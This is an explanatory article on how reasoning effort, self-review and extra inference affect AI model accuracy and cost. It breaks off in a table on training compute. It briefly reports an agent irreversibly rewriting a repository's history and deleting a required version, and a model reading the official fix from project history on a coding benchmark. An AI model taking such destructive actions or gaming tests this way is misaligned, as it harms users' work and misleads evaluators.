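Flash solved 78 of 160 workflows without comparing plans, 82 when it compared two plans, and 81 when it compared four. With two plans, it solved 34 workflows that it had failed before and failed 30 that it had solved, so the small gain looks much more like luck than better planning.

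The large losses in some other models are weak evidence about planning, because most of those models' attempts ended before they did anything in the apps. With two plans, gpt-oss-120b failed to produce a usable plan or choice in 117 of 160 workflows, and MiniMax in 159.

Regular self-review was more clearly harmful. Flash's successes fell from 78 to 55, with 34 workflows lost and 11 gained, and the drop remained statistically significant after correcting for all 44 comparisons in the study. On terminal tasks, Flash fell from three successes to none. The reviews stayed in the text that the model read before each later step, so bad advice could have affected all of those steps. The benchmark's terms of use kept Yang and colleagues from reading individual workflow runs, so they couldn't determine what the reviews had got wrong.

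*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GLM-5.2 made an irreversible mistake while cleaning up a software repository. At its maximum effort setting, the model did more checking than at a lower one, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a saved version that the grader required. Its checks didn't cover that requirement. At the lower setting, the model passed.

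These examples suggest that irreversible actions and weak feedback may be one reason extra inference helps less in workflows. Yang and colleagues can't separate these causes from others, because the four groups of tasks also differ in difficulty and in how the methods work.

### What the same money buys from a stronger model

Another option is to pay for a better model, so the table compares Opus 5.5 with the most accurate cheap-model setup on each kind of task. Costs are averages per task, at DeepSeek's peak prices.

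| Kind of task | Opus 5.5, one attempt | Best cheap arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57 of 60, $0.103 | Flash with three answers and a judge: 52 of 60, $0.176 |
| Programming | 93 of 100, $0.028 | Flash with one answer: 99 of 100, $0.013 |
| App workflows | 148 of 160, $0.097 | Flash with two plans: 82 of 160, $0.020 |
| Terminal work | 13 of 30, $1.93 | Flash with one attempt: 3 of 30, $0.307 |

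In mathematics, Opus was more accurate than Flash with a judge, and cheaper at DeepSeek's peak prices. Outside peak hours, DeepSeek charges about half as much, which makes Flash cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. Flash with a judge then costs $0.088 each time and gets 52 answers right, while a vote among three Flash answers costs $0.072 and gets 50 right.

In programming, the best arrangement was a single answer from Flash, with no extra inference. A second answer raised GLM-5's score by 15 points, but GLM-5 still solved 18 fewer problems than Flash and cost $0.212 per problem, about 16 times as much.

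Flash outscored Opus in programming mostly because the grading system lacked numpy, a common mathematics library. Six of Opus's seven failures were programs that used numpy. With it installed, Opus also scored 99.

### How far the SELF-POT results reach

Each model tried each method once per task, so luck could explain many of the smaller differences. Even Flash's rise from 46 to 52 in mathematics is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The revision results come from only two models and one round of criticism.

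Scores on agent tasks also depend heavily on the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. Flash completed 10% of the terminal tasks in SELF-POT, but it can score higher. DeepSeek's model card, reproduced in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, gives 31.2% on the benchmark those tasks came from. DeepSeek used its own harness, a higher effort setting and the benchmark's own selection of tasks, so the harness alone may not explain the difference.

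The methods were deliberately simple. None used a trained verifier or a search nearly as long as the one DeepSeek ran over olympiad proofs. The starting point was also high, because the single answers came from models that already reasoned at length and, in programming, could run the samples before submitting. SELF-POT therefore measures what an outer program adds to a reasoning model. It doesn't measure what the model gains from its own reasoning, which testers can estimate by changing the effort setting.

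### How a model learns effort levels

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report, explains how DeepSeek taught the model to follow such a setting. A line in the prompt gives an effort value b between 1 and 100. During reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each of several effort values, and each attempt's reward is reduced by

min{C, k(b) × ℓ/L}, where k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

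Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, and C limits the deduction. The factor k(b) controls how much each token adds to the deduction. It equals k₀, its highest value, at b_min, the lowest effort value used in training. It falls as b rises, and τ controls how fast.

DeepSeek's customers can choose low, high or max effort, which correspond to b values of 50, 75 and 100. If τ were 25, the reward penalty per token would be 37% as large at high effort as at low effort, and 14% as large at max. A check that rarely changes the answer could then reduce the total reward at low effort but increase it at max.

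Training compares each attempt only with others at the same effort value. If it compared short attempts at low effort with long ones at high effort, the model might learn one compromise length for all effort values.

### Scores at each effort level

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 43 on the index at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at both high and xhigh, and 57 at max. Nine of the 14 points gained came from raising effort from low to medium. Going from high to max added two points and doubled the average time per task, from 9.4 minutes to the 19.2 reported in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

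Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it an index score of 58 at low effort and 66 at max effort, which used 11 times as many output tokens. On a different version of the index, it scored 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at xhigh and 49 at max, so moving from xhigh to max brought no further gain.

The effect is uneven across benchmarks, which an average hides. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at every effort level under two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

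| Effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model had only its notes, raising effort from low to max more than tripled its score. When it also had its earlier reasoning, it was close to perfect at every effort level. A large gain from effort can therefore come partly from the model redoing work that the harness discarded. ARC Prize doesn't explain why low effort did worse than none.

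DeepSeek's V4 models, the small Flash and the larger Pro, are another case where effort makes up for size better in reasoning than in recall. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a significant gap between the two on tests of knowledge, but Flash at maximum effort beat the previous best open model at mathematics and coding. According to figures reproduced by AMAImedia, Flash's rating on the programming site Codeforces was 3289 at maximum effort, and Pro's was 3348. When DeepSeek tested both models on a verified version of SimpleQA before post-training, Flash answered 30.1% of the questions correctly and Pro 55.2%.

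### More effort for agents

The best-known evidence against higher effort comes from agents, models that use tools over many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering web browsing, coding, science and customer service. It compared two effort levels for four models, and the higher level gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

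According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the count of 21 includes ties. The paper tested four models from 2025: o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant 4,096 thinking tokens, 1/32 of what Yang and colleagues allowed for each step of a workflow. The result is a good reason to test different effort levels on agent tasks, but it's weak evidence about later models that reason for much longer while using tools.

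Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search the records of 1,634 runs on three of the benchmarks. Agents that checked their results with tools, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that corrected a failed tool call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Checking and correcting may have caused some of these successes, but both may also be easier on tasks that the agent is already good at.

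The records showed some agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. The benchmarks scored these runs zero, the same as runs in which the agent declined to act, although only the wrong bookings would cost a real customer money.

Newer models have made some large gains with higher effort. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests whether agents can make scientific discoveries in simulated worlds. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 32 of 84 attempts at its default effort and 57 at max. The max runs also had a limit of 393,216 tokens per call instead of 16,384, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

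*GameASG-Bench* (2026) varied only the reasoning effort of an older model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as it built computer games. The model completed 7 of 47 tasks at low effort, using an average of about 38,000 reasoning tokens; 19 at high effort, using about 138,000; and 18 at max effort, using about 189,000. At max effort it passed the largest share of individual checks but completed one game fewer than at high effort, because a game counted as complete only if it met a stricter standard.

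Some apparent gains come from finding the answer instead of working it out. SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to fix problems in real software projects, and the original version left each project's history in place, sometimes including the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and all eight models in the study scored lower at their highest effort settings.

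Higher effort can also narrow an agent's attention. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested six models on shared work. High effort raised the scores of five by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Kimi's largest reported drop came on tasks where the shared files contained a problem that nobody had been assigned. On the subset of these tasks whose main work it could do alone at either effort setting, it passed 52% of runs at default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89, so it thought longer about its own assignment and read less of the shared files.

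## What does longer thinking cost, and when does it stop helping?

On many tests, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model writes. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of points, so later gains take many more tokens than early ones.

### The price of the next 10 points

The best-known example is the chart OpenAI published with o1. According to Epoch AI, Ord reads it as showing that 100 times more inference took the model from about 20% to about 80% on AIME. That is 60 points for two factors of ten, so

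accuracy = 20 + 30 log₁₀ c

where c is the computing per question as a multiple of the starting amount. Each further 10 points multiplies the computing by 10^(1/3), or about 2.15.

| Accuracy | Computing per question | Added for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 46.4 | 24.9 |
| 80% | 100 | 53.6 |

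Suppose an answer costs one cent at 20% accuracy. On 1,000 questions, raising accuracy to 30% costs about $11.50 more and yields 100 more right answers, at 11.5 cents each. Raising it from 70% to 80% also yields 100 more, but at $5.36 each.

The line is only a rough guide, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and plotted few points, and the line cannot keep rising past 100%. But a more recent model gives a similar slope. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort value from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. At that rate, a 10-point gain would take 2.7 times as many tokens.

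The gains from longer thinking can almost vanish near the top of the effort scale. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that returns diminished sharply beyond moderate effort in every model family it covered that had several effort settings, and that accuracy fell in some cases. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from high to xhigh improved its GPQA Diamond score by 0.3 points.

One likely reason the curve is gradual is that some tasks need far more work than others, so each larger budget makes more tasks solvable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with agents in *More compute, more capability* (2026). On a set of short hacking exercises, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million.

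Returns look better on a measure with no upper limit. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, distinguishes scores that rise with the logarithm of spending from those that follow a power law. For a power law, returns can be summarised by the elasticity, which is the change in the logarithm of the score divided by the change in the logarithm of spending. AISI estimated the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete with an 80% success rate, measuring length by the time a human needs. When the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the task length rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Seven times the length for 20 times the tokens gives an elasticity of about 0.65.

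### Token limits, waiting and the bill

A token limit is a poor guide to how many tokens an answer uses, because a model often stops well before reaching it. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none, because the lower limit had cut answers off. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers, made one worse, and increased average use by only 2.9 tokens.

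Setting the limit too low is much more harmful. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested reasoning models under progressively tighter limits. Qwen3-Next-80B used 8,619 tokens on average when it had no tight limit. It scored 88.0% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 77.3% with 16,000 and 60.2% with 8,000. The 16,000 limit was nearly twice the model's average length but still lowered its score by 10.7 points, probably because a minority of questions need much longer chains.

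Models that normally wrote more lost accuracy faster as the token limit fell. They also weren't necessarily more accurate to begin with. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Plus were both around 91% accurate, but Gemini averaged 4,844 tokens and Qwen averaged 18,099.

Longer thinking also takes more time, because a model writes the tokens of a chain one after another. On AIME 2026, the increase in effort that Wei and colleagues describe lengthened DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average answer from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, the user's wait would grow from 46 seconds to almost two minutes. That delay could make a voice assistant unusable, though it hardly matters for a proof that someone will read the next day.

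Each token also takes more compute as a chain grows. The usual estimate of 2N FLOPs per token leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with the earlier ones. In a standard model, this means comparing the thousandth token with 999 others and the ten-thousandth with 9,999. Doubling the length of a chain therefore roughly quadruples its total attention work. For each new token, the chip also has to fetch the stored data for all the earlier ones from memory.

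*Kinetics* (2025) included attention computation and memory access in its estimates for models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated how effective small models are. Extra inference helped more per unit of resources on models above about 14 billion parameters than on smaller ones. This weakens the case for replacing a large model with a small one that thinks longer, since the comparison by Snell and colleagues counted only 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. Newer designs make long chains less demanding by limiting how much earlier text the model processes for each new token, or by compressing the data it stores about that text.

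Customers who pay by the token pay these costs directly, even when the extra thinking doesn't help. With a flat subscription, the provider pays for the extra computing and usually recovers the cost through usage limits. In both cases, the model generally repeats its reasoning when another user asks the same question, and that reasoning is charged to the new user or counted against their limit.

### When more thinking makes answers worse

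In the jacket problem, a model that has correctly reached $66 might keep reasoning and switch to taxing the full $80, adding $8 to $60 and answering $68. Researchers call this overthinking. *The Reasoning Tax* suggests that tokens beyond what a task needs can cause such errors by introducing false alternatives, mistaken checks or a gradual drift from the instructions.

Longer reasoning rarely lowers accuracy on ordinary tests. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned longer. The researchers therefore built five main tasks to find when longer reasoning does lower accuracy, and added 15 tasks related to safety. They counted a decline only if it was larger than 2% and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

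They did find such declines, but they had designed the tasks to expose them, so the results don't show how common they are in everyday use. Longer reasoning also did little harm on an older collection of tasks on which larger models were known to do worse. Increasing a model's size and lengthening its reasoning therefore seem to cause different kinds of failure.

Wrong answers tend to come with longer chains, as *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found for Qwen3-8B on three sets of problems. Hard problems would produce this pattern because they lead to both long chains and mistakes, though people sometimes take it as evidence of overthinking. A better test of overthinking is to shorten the chains and see whether accuracy improves. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write 28% fewer tokens, its average accuracy fell by about a point, so excess length can't have been the main cause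 of its errors.

The stronger evidence that longer thinking does harm in ordinary use comes from tasks other than mathematics. In earlier experiments, longer thinking made models invent answers to factual questions they had previously declined, and one agent read less of its teammates' shared files at high reasoning effort. In those cases, the extra tokens did not supply the information the model lacked.

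### One long chain or several shorter ones

A user with spare tokens can lengthen one chain of reasoning or start several. On the o1 line, doubling the length adds about 9 points. The gain from a second independent attempt depends on how success is spread across questions, even if a perfect checker picks a correct answer whenever there is one. If the model has the same chance p of solving every question, the second attempt adds p(1 − p), which is 25 points when p is 50%. If the model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, the second attempt adds nothing.

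Real tests lie somewhere between the two, and most users don't have a perfect checker. OpenAI's vote over 64 samples added 9 points to o1's AIME score, about the same gain as a single doubling on the line. So while the line still holds, lengthening the chain takes much less compute for the same gain. Once the curve flattens, drawing more samples is one of the few remaining ways to use more compute.

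Some tasks can't be split into short attempts. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Thirty attempts of 1 million tokens each would use the same number of tokens, but all of them would probably run out before finishing the attack.

The best point to switch from extending a run to starting fresh attempts therefore depends on how much work the task needs. An agent needs a run long enough to do that work, but beyond that length, fresh attempts become more attractive, especially if a program can check whether they succeeded. They also finish sooner than one long run because they can run in parallel, and they need less attention computation. Two chains of 10,000 tokens need about half as much as one of 20,000.

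### Success falls exponentially as problems grow

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how both accuracy and length change with the size of a problem. They used five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. There were four tasks:

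- adding n whole numbers between 0 and 100
- deciding whether n brackets are properly nested
- deciding whether a string of n binary digits has an odd or even number of ones
- finding the number at a given position in a list of n

A short program can do any of these tasks, so the researchers could generate new problems of any size and check the answers automatically. They used 12 sizes from 2 to 500, with 100 problems per size for each task, and stopped a model if it had not finished after 75,000 tokens.

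The share of problems a model solved fell roughly exponentially with n:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) exp(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the chance of success on a problem of size zero, and p∞ is the level that accuracy approaches on very large problems. For a yes-or-no task, p∞ can be as high as 50%, since a model can guess. The important number, ν, determines how quickly accuracy falls. For addition, it was 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest. The table gives the resulting accuracy in the simplest case, with p₀ at 100% and p∞ at zero.

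| Numbers to add | 1.5 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 97% |
| 50 | 15% | 87% |
| 100 | 2% | 76% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 25% |

If the model had a fixed chance of making an uncorrected mistake with each added number, the fall would be exponential. Under that explanation, the chance is about 3.7% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. Laber and colleagues didn't test whether the mistakes arise this way.

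Larger models handled larger problems, but the gain was proportionally smaller than the increase in model size. For addition, ν grew with the number of parameters to the power of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling ν would take about 2.7 times as many parameters.

Laber and colleagues looked only at correct answers and found that their length grew as a power of the problem's size. When the task was to find a number in a list, doubling the list made the output 43% to 48% longer. Across the tasks, they found no strong evidence that larger models needed fewer tokens. Each token takes more computing in a larger model, so a correct answer from the 70-billion-parameter model took about 47 times as much computing as one of the same length from the smallest model.

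Which model uses less computing per right answer depends on the size of the problem. Suppose a perfect checker lets the small model keep trying until it succeeds, and every attempt is equally long. With the simplified figures for addition, the small model uses less for sums of up to about 110 numbers. Beyond that, it fails so often that the large model uses less. At 150 numbers, the small model would need almost 300 attempts on average.

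Laber and colleagues offer two explanations for why token use did not fall. A method may need a certain number of steps however capable the model is, and training rarely rewards short answers. The choice of models may also have contributed, because all five learned from R1's chains and could have copied their length. The four tasks are also far simpler than most real work. Other models differ a lot in how many tokens they need, as the comparison between Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Plus shows. Token use may therefore depend more on how developers train a model than on its size.

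### Thinking beyond the trained length

During reinforcement learning, a model has a limited amount of compute for each problem. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two things that can happen when a user later allows it much more. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a task in training. In the first kind of scaling, extra thinking helps up to about 100,000 tokens and then stops helping. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, the model continues to improve at a million tokens or even a billion.

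A model shows compute extrapolation if a method it learned to use in training, such as a longer chain of thought or a larger team of agents, keeps improving its performance beyond N FLOPs on a task. Tillman sets N so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than N FLOPs each. This way, one unusual training task can't change the cut-off.

Two numbers describe how well this works. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with the gains that the earlier trend would have predicted. If f is the curve fitted to performance below N, the slope at a larger amount of compute C is the number p for which

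actual performance = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 50% at N and the earlier trend predicts 80% at ten times N. If the model scores 65% at ten times N, it has made half the predicted gain, so p is 0.5. If it still scores 50%, p is zero.

Tillman believes that o1 and R1 were limited by their training lengths, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the year before the essay, perhaps only in some fields. The 2025 paper *e3* supports the first claim. It found that most reasoning models of the time did not keep improving on hard problems beyond the token budgets they were trained with. It also found that a model can keep improving if it is trained to use its budget to chain together attempts, checks and revisions, and to test several ideas before settling on an answer.

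AISI reports that until recently, letting agents use more tokens rarely helped them with hacking tasks, because many models soon lost track of their progress or failed to recover from errors. In its 2026 tests, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. For models released over the previous year, the trend in the length of the tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

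This evidence shows that newer models can use more computing, but not that they can extrapolate beyond the amount used in training. A model that improves up to 50 million tokens may have trained on tasks of that length. Developers don't publish how much computing they used per training task, so outsiders can't rule this out, and Tillman acknowledges that the difference is mostly invisible to them. The *e3* result doesn't have this problem, because its researchers knew the training budget.

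A plateau is also hard to interpret. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a flat curve may mean that more compute doesn't help, or that the test doesn't let the model use it effectively. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, GPT-6 Astra's scores depended far more on whether the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning than on the effort level.

Tillman expects the gains from longer thinking to have a higher ceiling in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise small steps forward. AISI's results are consistent with this. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running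 code.

If Tillman is right, a safety test with a modest budget could miss abilities that a well-funded user would find. Testing a model only up to the reasoning lengths it used in training would no longer be enough.

### Will thinking stay expensive?

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long the recurring cost of inference will remain a burden. Ord argues that reinforcement learning works largely by making long outputs useful, so its gains require paying for those outputs each time the model is used.

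In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year. It falls because developers train smaller models on the output of larger ones and train models to reason more concisely, and because chips and the software that runs models become more efficient.

Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To reach roughly 27% accuracy, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. That is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

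A task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years if costs fall tenfold each year, or $2,000 if they fall fivefold. Epoch AI also gives reasons why the trend may be weaker than it looks. Small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks but are less dependable elsewhere, and models below a certain size may not be able to act as capable agents. Epoch AI's estimate is based on models from 2025 and earlier.

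Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different costs. The price of last year's abilities can fall quickly while people who want the newest ones keep paying a lot, because they move on to longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the cost per task rises. Models may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be spending more on compute relative to what a person would cost for the same job.

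Suppose running a model used to cost $5 for a job that a person would do for $50, and now costs $500 for a job that a person would do for $5,000. The bill is 100 times larger, but the model is still ten times cheaper than the person. If the model instead cost $40 for the original $50 job, most of the saving would be gone. Higher costs limit how far developers can go with longer thinking only when the model becomes more expensive relative to a person doing the same job.

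AISI gives conflicting evidence about which kind is happening. For hacking and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew as a power of the time a skilled human would take, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. An exponent of 1.0 means that tokens per hour of human work stay constant as tasks get longer, and 0.7 means that they fall. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Those round numbers rise much faster than the exponents imply, and would mean that longer tasks need more tokens per hour of human work.

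The trend over time supports Epoch AI's view. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of hacking task that leading models could complete doubled about every 4.7 months from late 2024. That is nearly a sixfold increase each year for the same number of tokens, although the price of a token may have changed. The evidence so far suggests that a given task quickly gets cheaper, while total spending depends on how ambitious users' tasks become.

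### Teaching a model when to stop

Developers can also save tokens by removing thinking that doesn't help. Kang and colleagues used a separate program to cut off Qwen3-8B's reflection, which saved a quarter of its tokens but lowered its score by about three points. Other researchers have instead changed what the model itself writes.

The simplest way to shorten reasoning needs no training. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied passages in which a model only confirms what it has already worked out. The model was usually less sure of the first word of such a passage, often "wait", than of the first word of other reflections. When the probability of "wait" was below a threshold, they set it to zero, so the model had to choose another word. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4%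 to 18.7% with almost no loss of accuracy. Blocking the word can also prevent a useful check, although the model can still start one with different words.

A model can also learn to stop through its reward. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a program finds the first right answer in each chain and penalises what follows:

reward = correctness score − (tokens after the first right answer ÷ all tokens)

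Suppose a correct chain has 8,000 tokens, its first right answer comes at token 5,000, and the correctness score is 1. The penalty is 3,000/8,000, or 0.375, which leaves a reward of 0.625. If the model instead gives a wrong answer at token 5,000 and corrects it at the end, there is no penalty. The reward therefore discourages the model from repeatedly confirming a right answer, without discouraging correction.

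The researchers first fine-tuned models on cleaned-up reasoning chains that left out the usual closing summary, then trained them with this reward on about 13,000 math problems. The table gives averages over seven tests, including science, programming and long documents.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.9% | 48.3% | −22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 68.7% | −28% |
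| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 72.2% | −40% |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter copy of R1 | 50.3% | 50.7% | −26% |

For Qwen3-8B, the fine-tuning alone cut token use by about 10% and left accuracy almost unchanged, so the summaries contributed nothing. The saving was much smaller on the programming test, at 8%, probably because all the training problems were mathematical. The three Qwen3 models lost accuracy, which suggests that some of the checks had been useful. When someone uses the model, it has no answer key to confirm its first answer, so a model that has learned to stop early will sometimes stop on a wrong one.

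Self-Verifying Refinement (SVR) makes that judgement explicit. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR*, trained a model to end each attempt with a verdict on its answer and a probability that the answer is right. A program returns the answer if the attempt is complete, the verdict is "correct" and the probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, the program gives the model the problem, the latest draft and the model's assessment for another attempt. If the verdict was "correct" but the probability was too low, the model re-examines the step most likely to be wrong. If the verdict was "incorrect" or "unsure", it looks for the error and repairs it.

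Each new attempt includes only the latest draft, so the text the model reads doesn't keep growing. A higher threshold makes the program continue more often, which uses more tokens and gives the model more chances to correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one.

In training, the model always completes a fixed number of attempts, and the reward is averaged over all of them. One part of the reward rises when the model corrects a wrong answer or keeps a right one, and falls when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Another part rewards a low Brier score, with a further deduction for calling a wrong answer correct. No part rewards using fewer attempts. The number of attempts falls later, when the program begins to act on the model's assessments of its answers.

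SVR averaged 56.3% accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems with Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. It used an average of 2.99 attempts per problem, while the fixed-length methods used ten. The best fixed-length method without outside feedback scored 7.5 points lower. A vote over ten answers from the same kind of model, trained with ordinary GRPO, was about as accurate as SVR but used roughly twice as many tokens.

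SVR also scored 4.4 points higher than a method that received outside feedback on whether its answers were right, but the two systems were trained differently, so the result doesn't show that a model's own judgement is better than outside feedback. A more informative test used the same trained SVR model but stopped it after a fixed number of attempts on every problem. No fixed number worked as well as letting the model decide when to stop, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making that decision separately for each problem. Chen, Lin and Wang tested only one small model on mathematics. A larger model that is overconfident on open research problems, as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was, could stop too soon under the same rule.

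## Do the gains come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer thinking?

Reinforcement learning changes a reasoning model's parameters, so it may make better use of each token than its base model does. It also writes many more tokens. The developer pays for the training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer.

### Dividing the gain in two

In October 2025, Ord tried to separate these effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He needed scores for a reasoning model and its base model. Following Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, he used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5.

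Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. The older model wrote short answers and scored a little below that line. The gain from reinforcement learning at equal length is the vertical distance from the older model's score up to the line. The gain from longer chains of thought is the further rise along the line to Sonnet 3.7's highest score.

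| Test | Added at equal length | Added by longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers.

Ho and Berg credited about half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. To estimate the effect of training, they compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned off. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of the difference came from longer output.

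Ord's split depends on the order in which he adds the two changes. He starts with the older model, adds reinforcement learning, and then adds length. To add length first, he would need the older model's score with chains 30 times longer, which his data don't include. If that model gained nothing from the extra tokens, length would add 0 points on MATH and reinforcement learning would add all 34. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long chains productively, so the 28 points he credits to length need both changes. For this pair of models, his figures do show that most of the improvement disappears if the user doesn't pay for the longer chains.

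### Reading an exchange rate off OpenAI's charts

The next month, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord asked what a developer gains from more reinforcement learning. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one plotting AIME accuracy against inference compute and the other against training compute. OpenAI later added relative amounts of compute to the horizontal axes, which show that each chart covers about a 100-fold increase.

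Over that range, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% with more inference. The reinforcement learning line is roughly half as steep. Because the axis is logarithmic, reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain in accuracy, so Ord concludes that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning matches 100 times more inference.

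Ord's figure is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in training, a 60-point gain takes 10^(2 × 60/33), or about 4,300, times more training. A later OpenAI chart, published with o3, gives a number closer to Ord's. It shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training increases a thousandfold for o1 and then another tenfold for o3. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times more training.

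Ord checked the rule against the models' use of tokens. He estimates that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. Ten times the training therefore had about the same effect as three times the inference, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests, but that comparison adds little because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's training and only observes that another tenfold increase would fit the pattern. Released models also differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so comparing them makes it look more effective than it is, as Ord had warned in October.

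### Why the cheap increases run out

According to Ord, reinforcement learning worked so well in 2024 and 2025, despite its poor returns, because developers started from a very small amount of it. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total when pretraining stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, with pretraining as 1 | Increase in the total from the row above |
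|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
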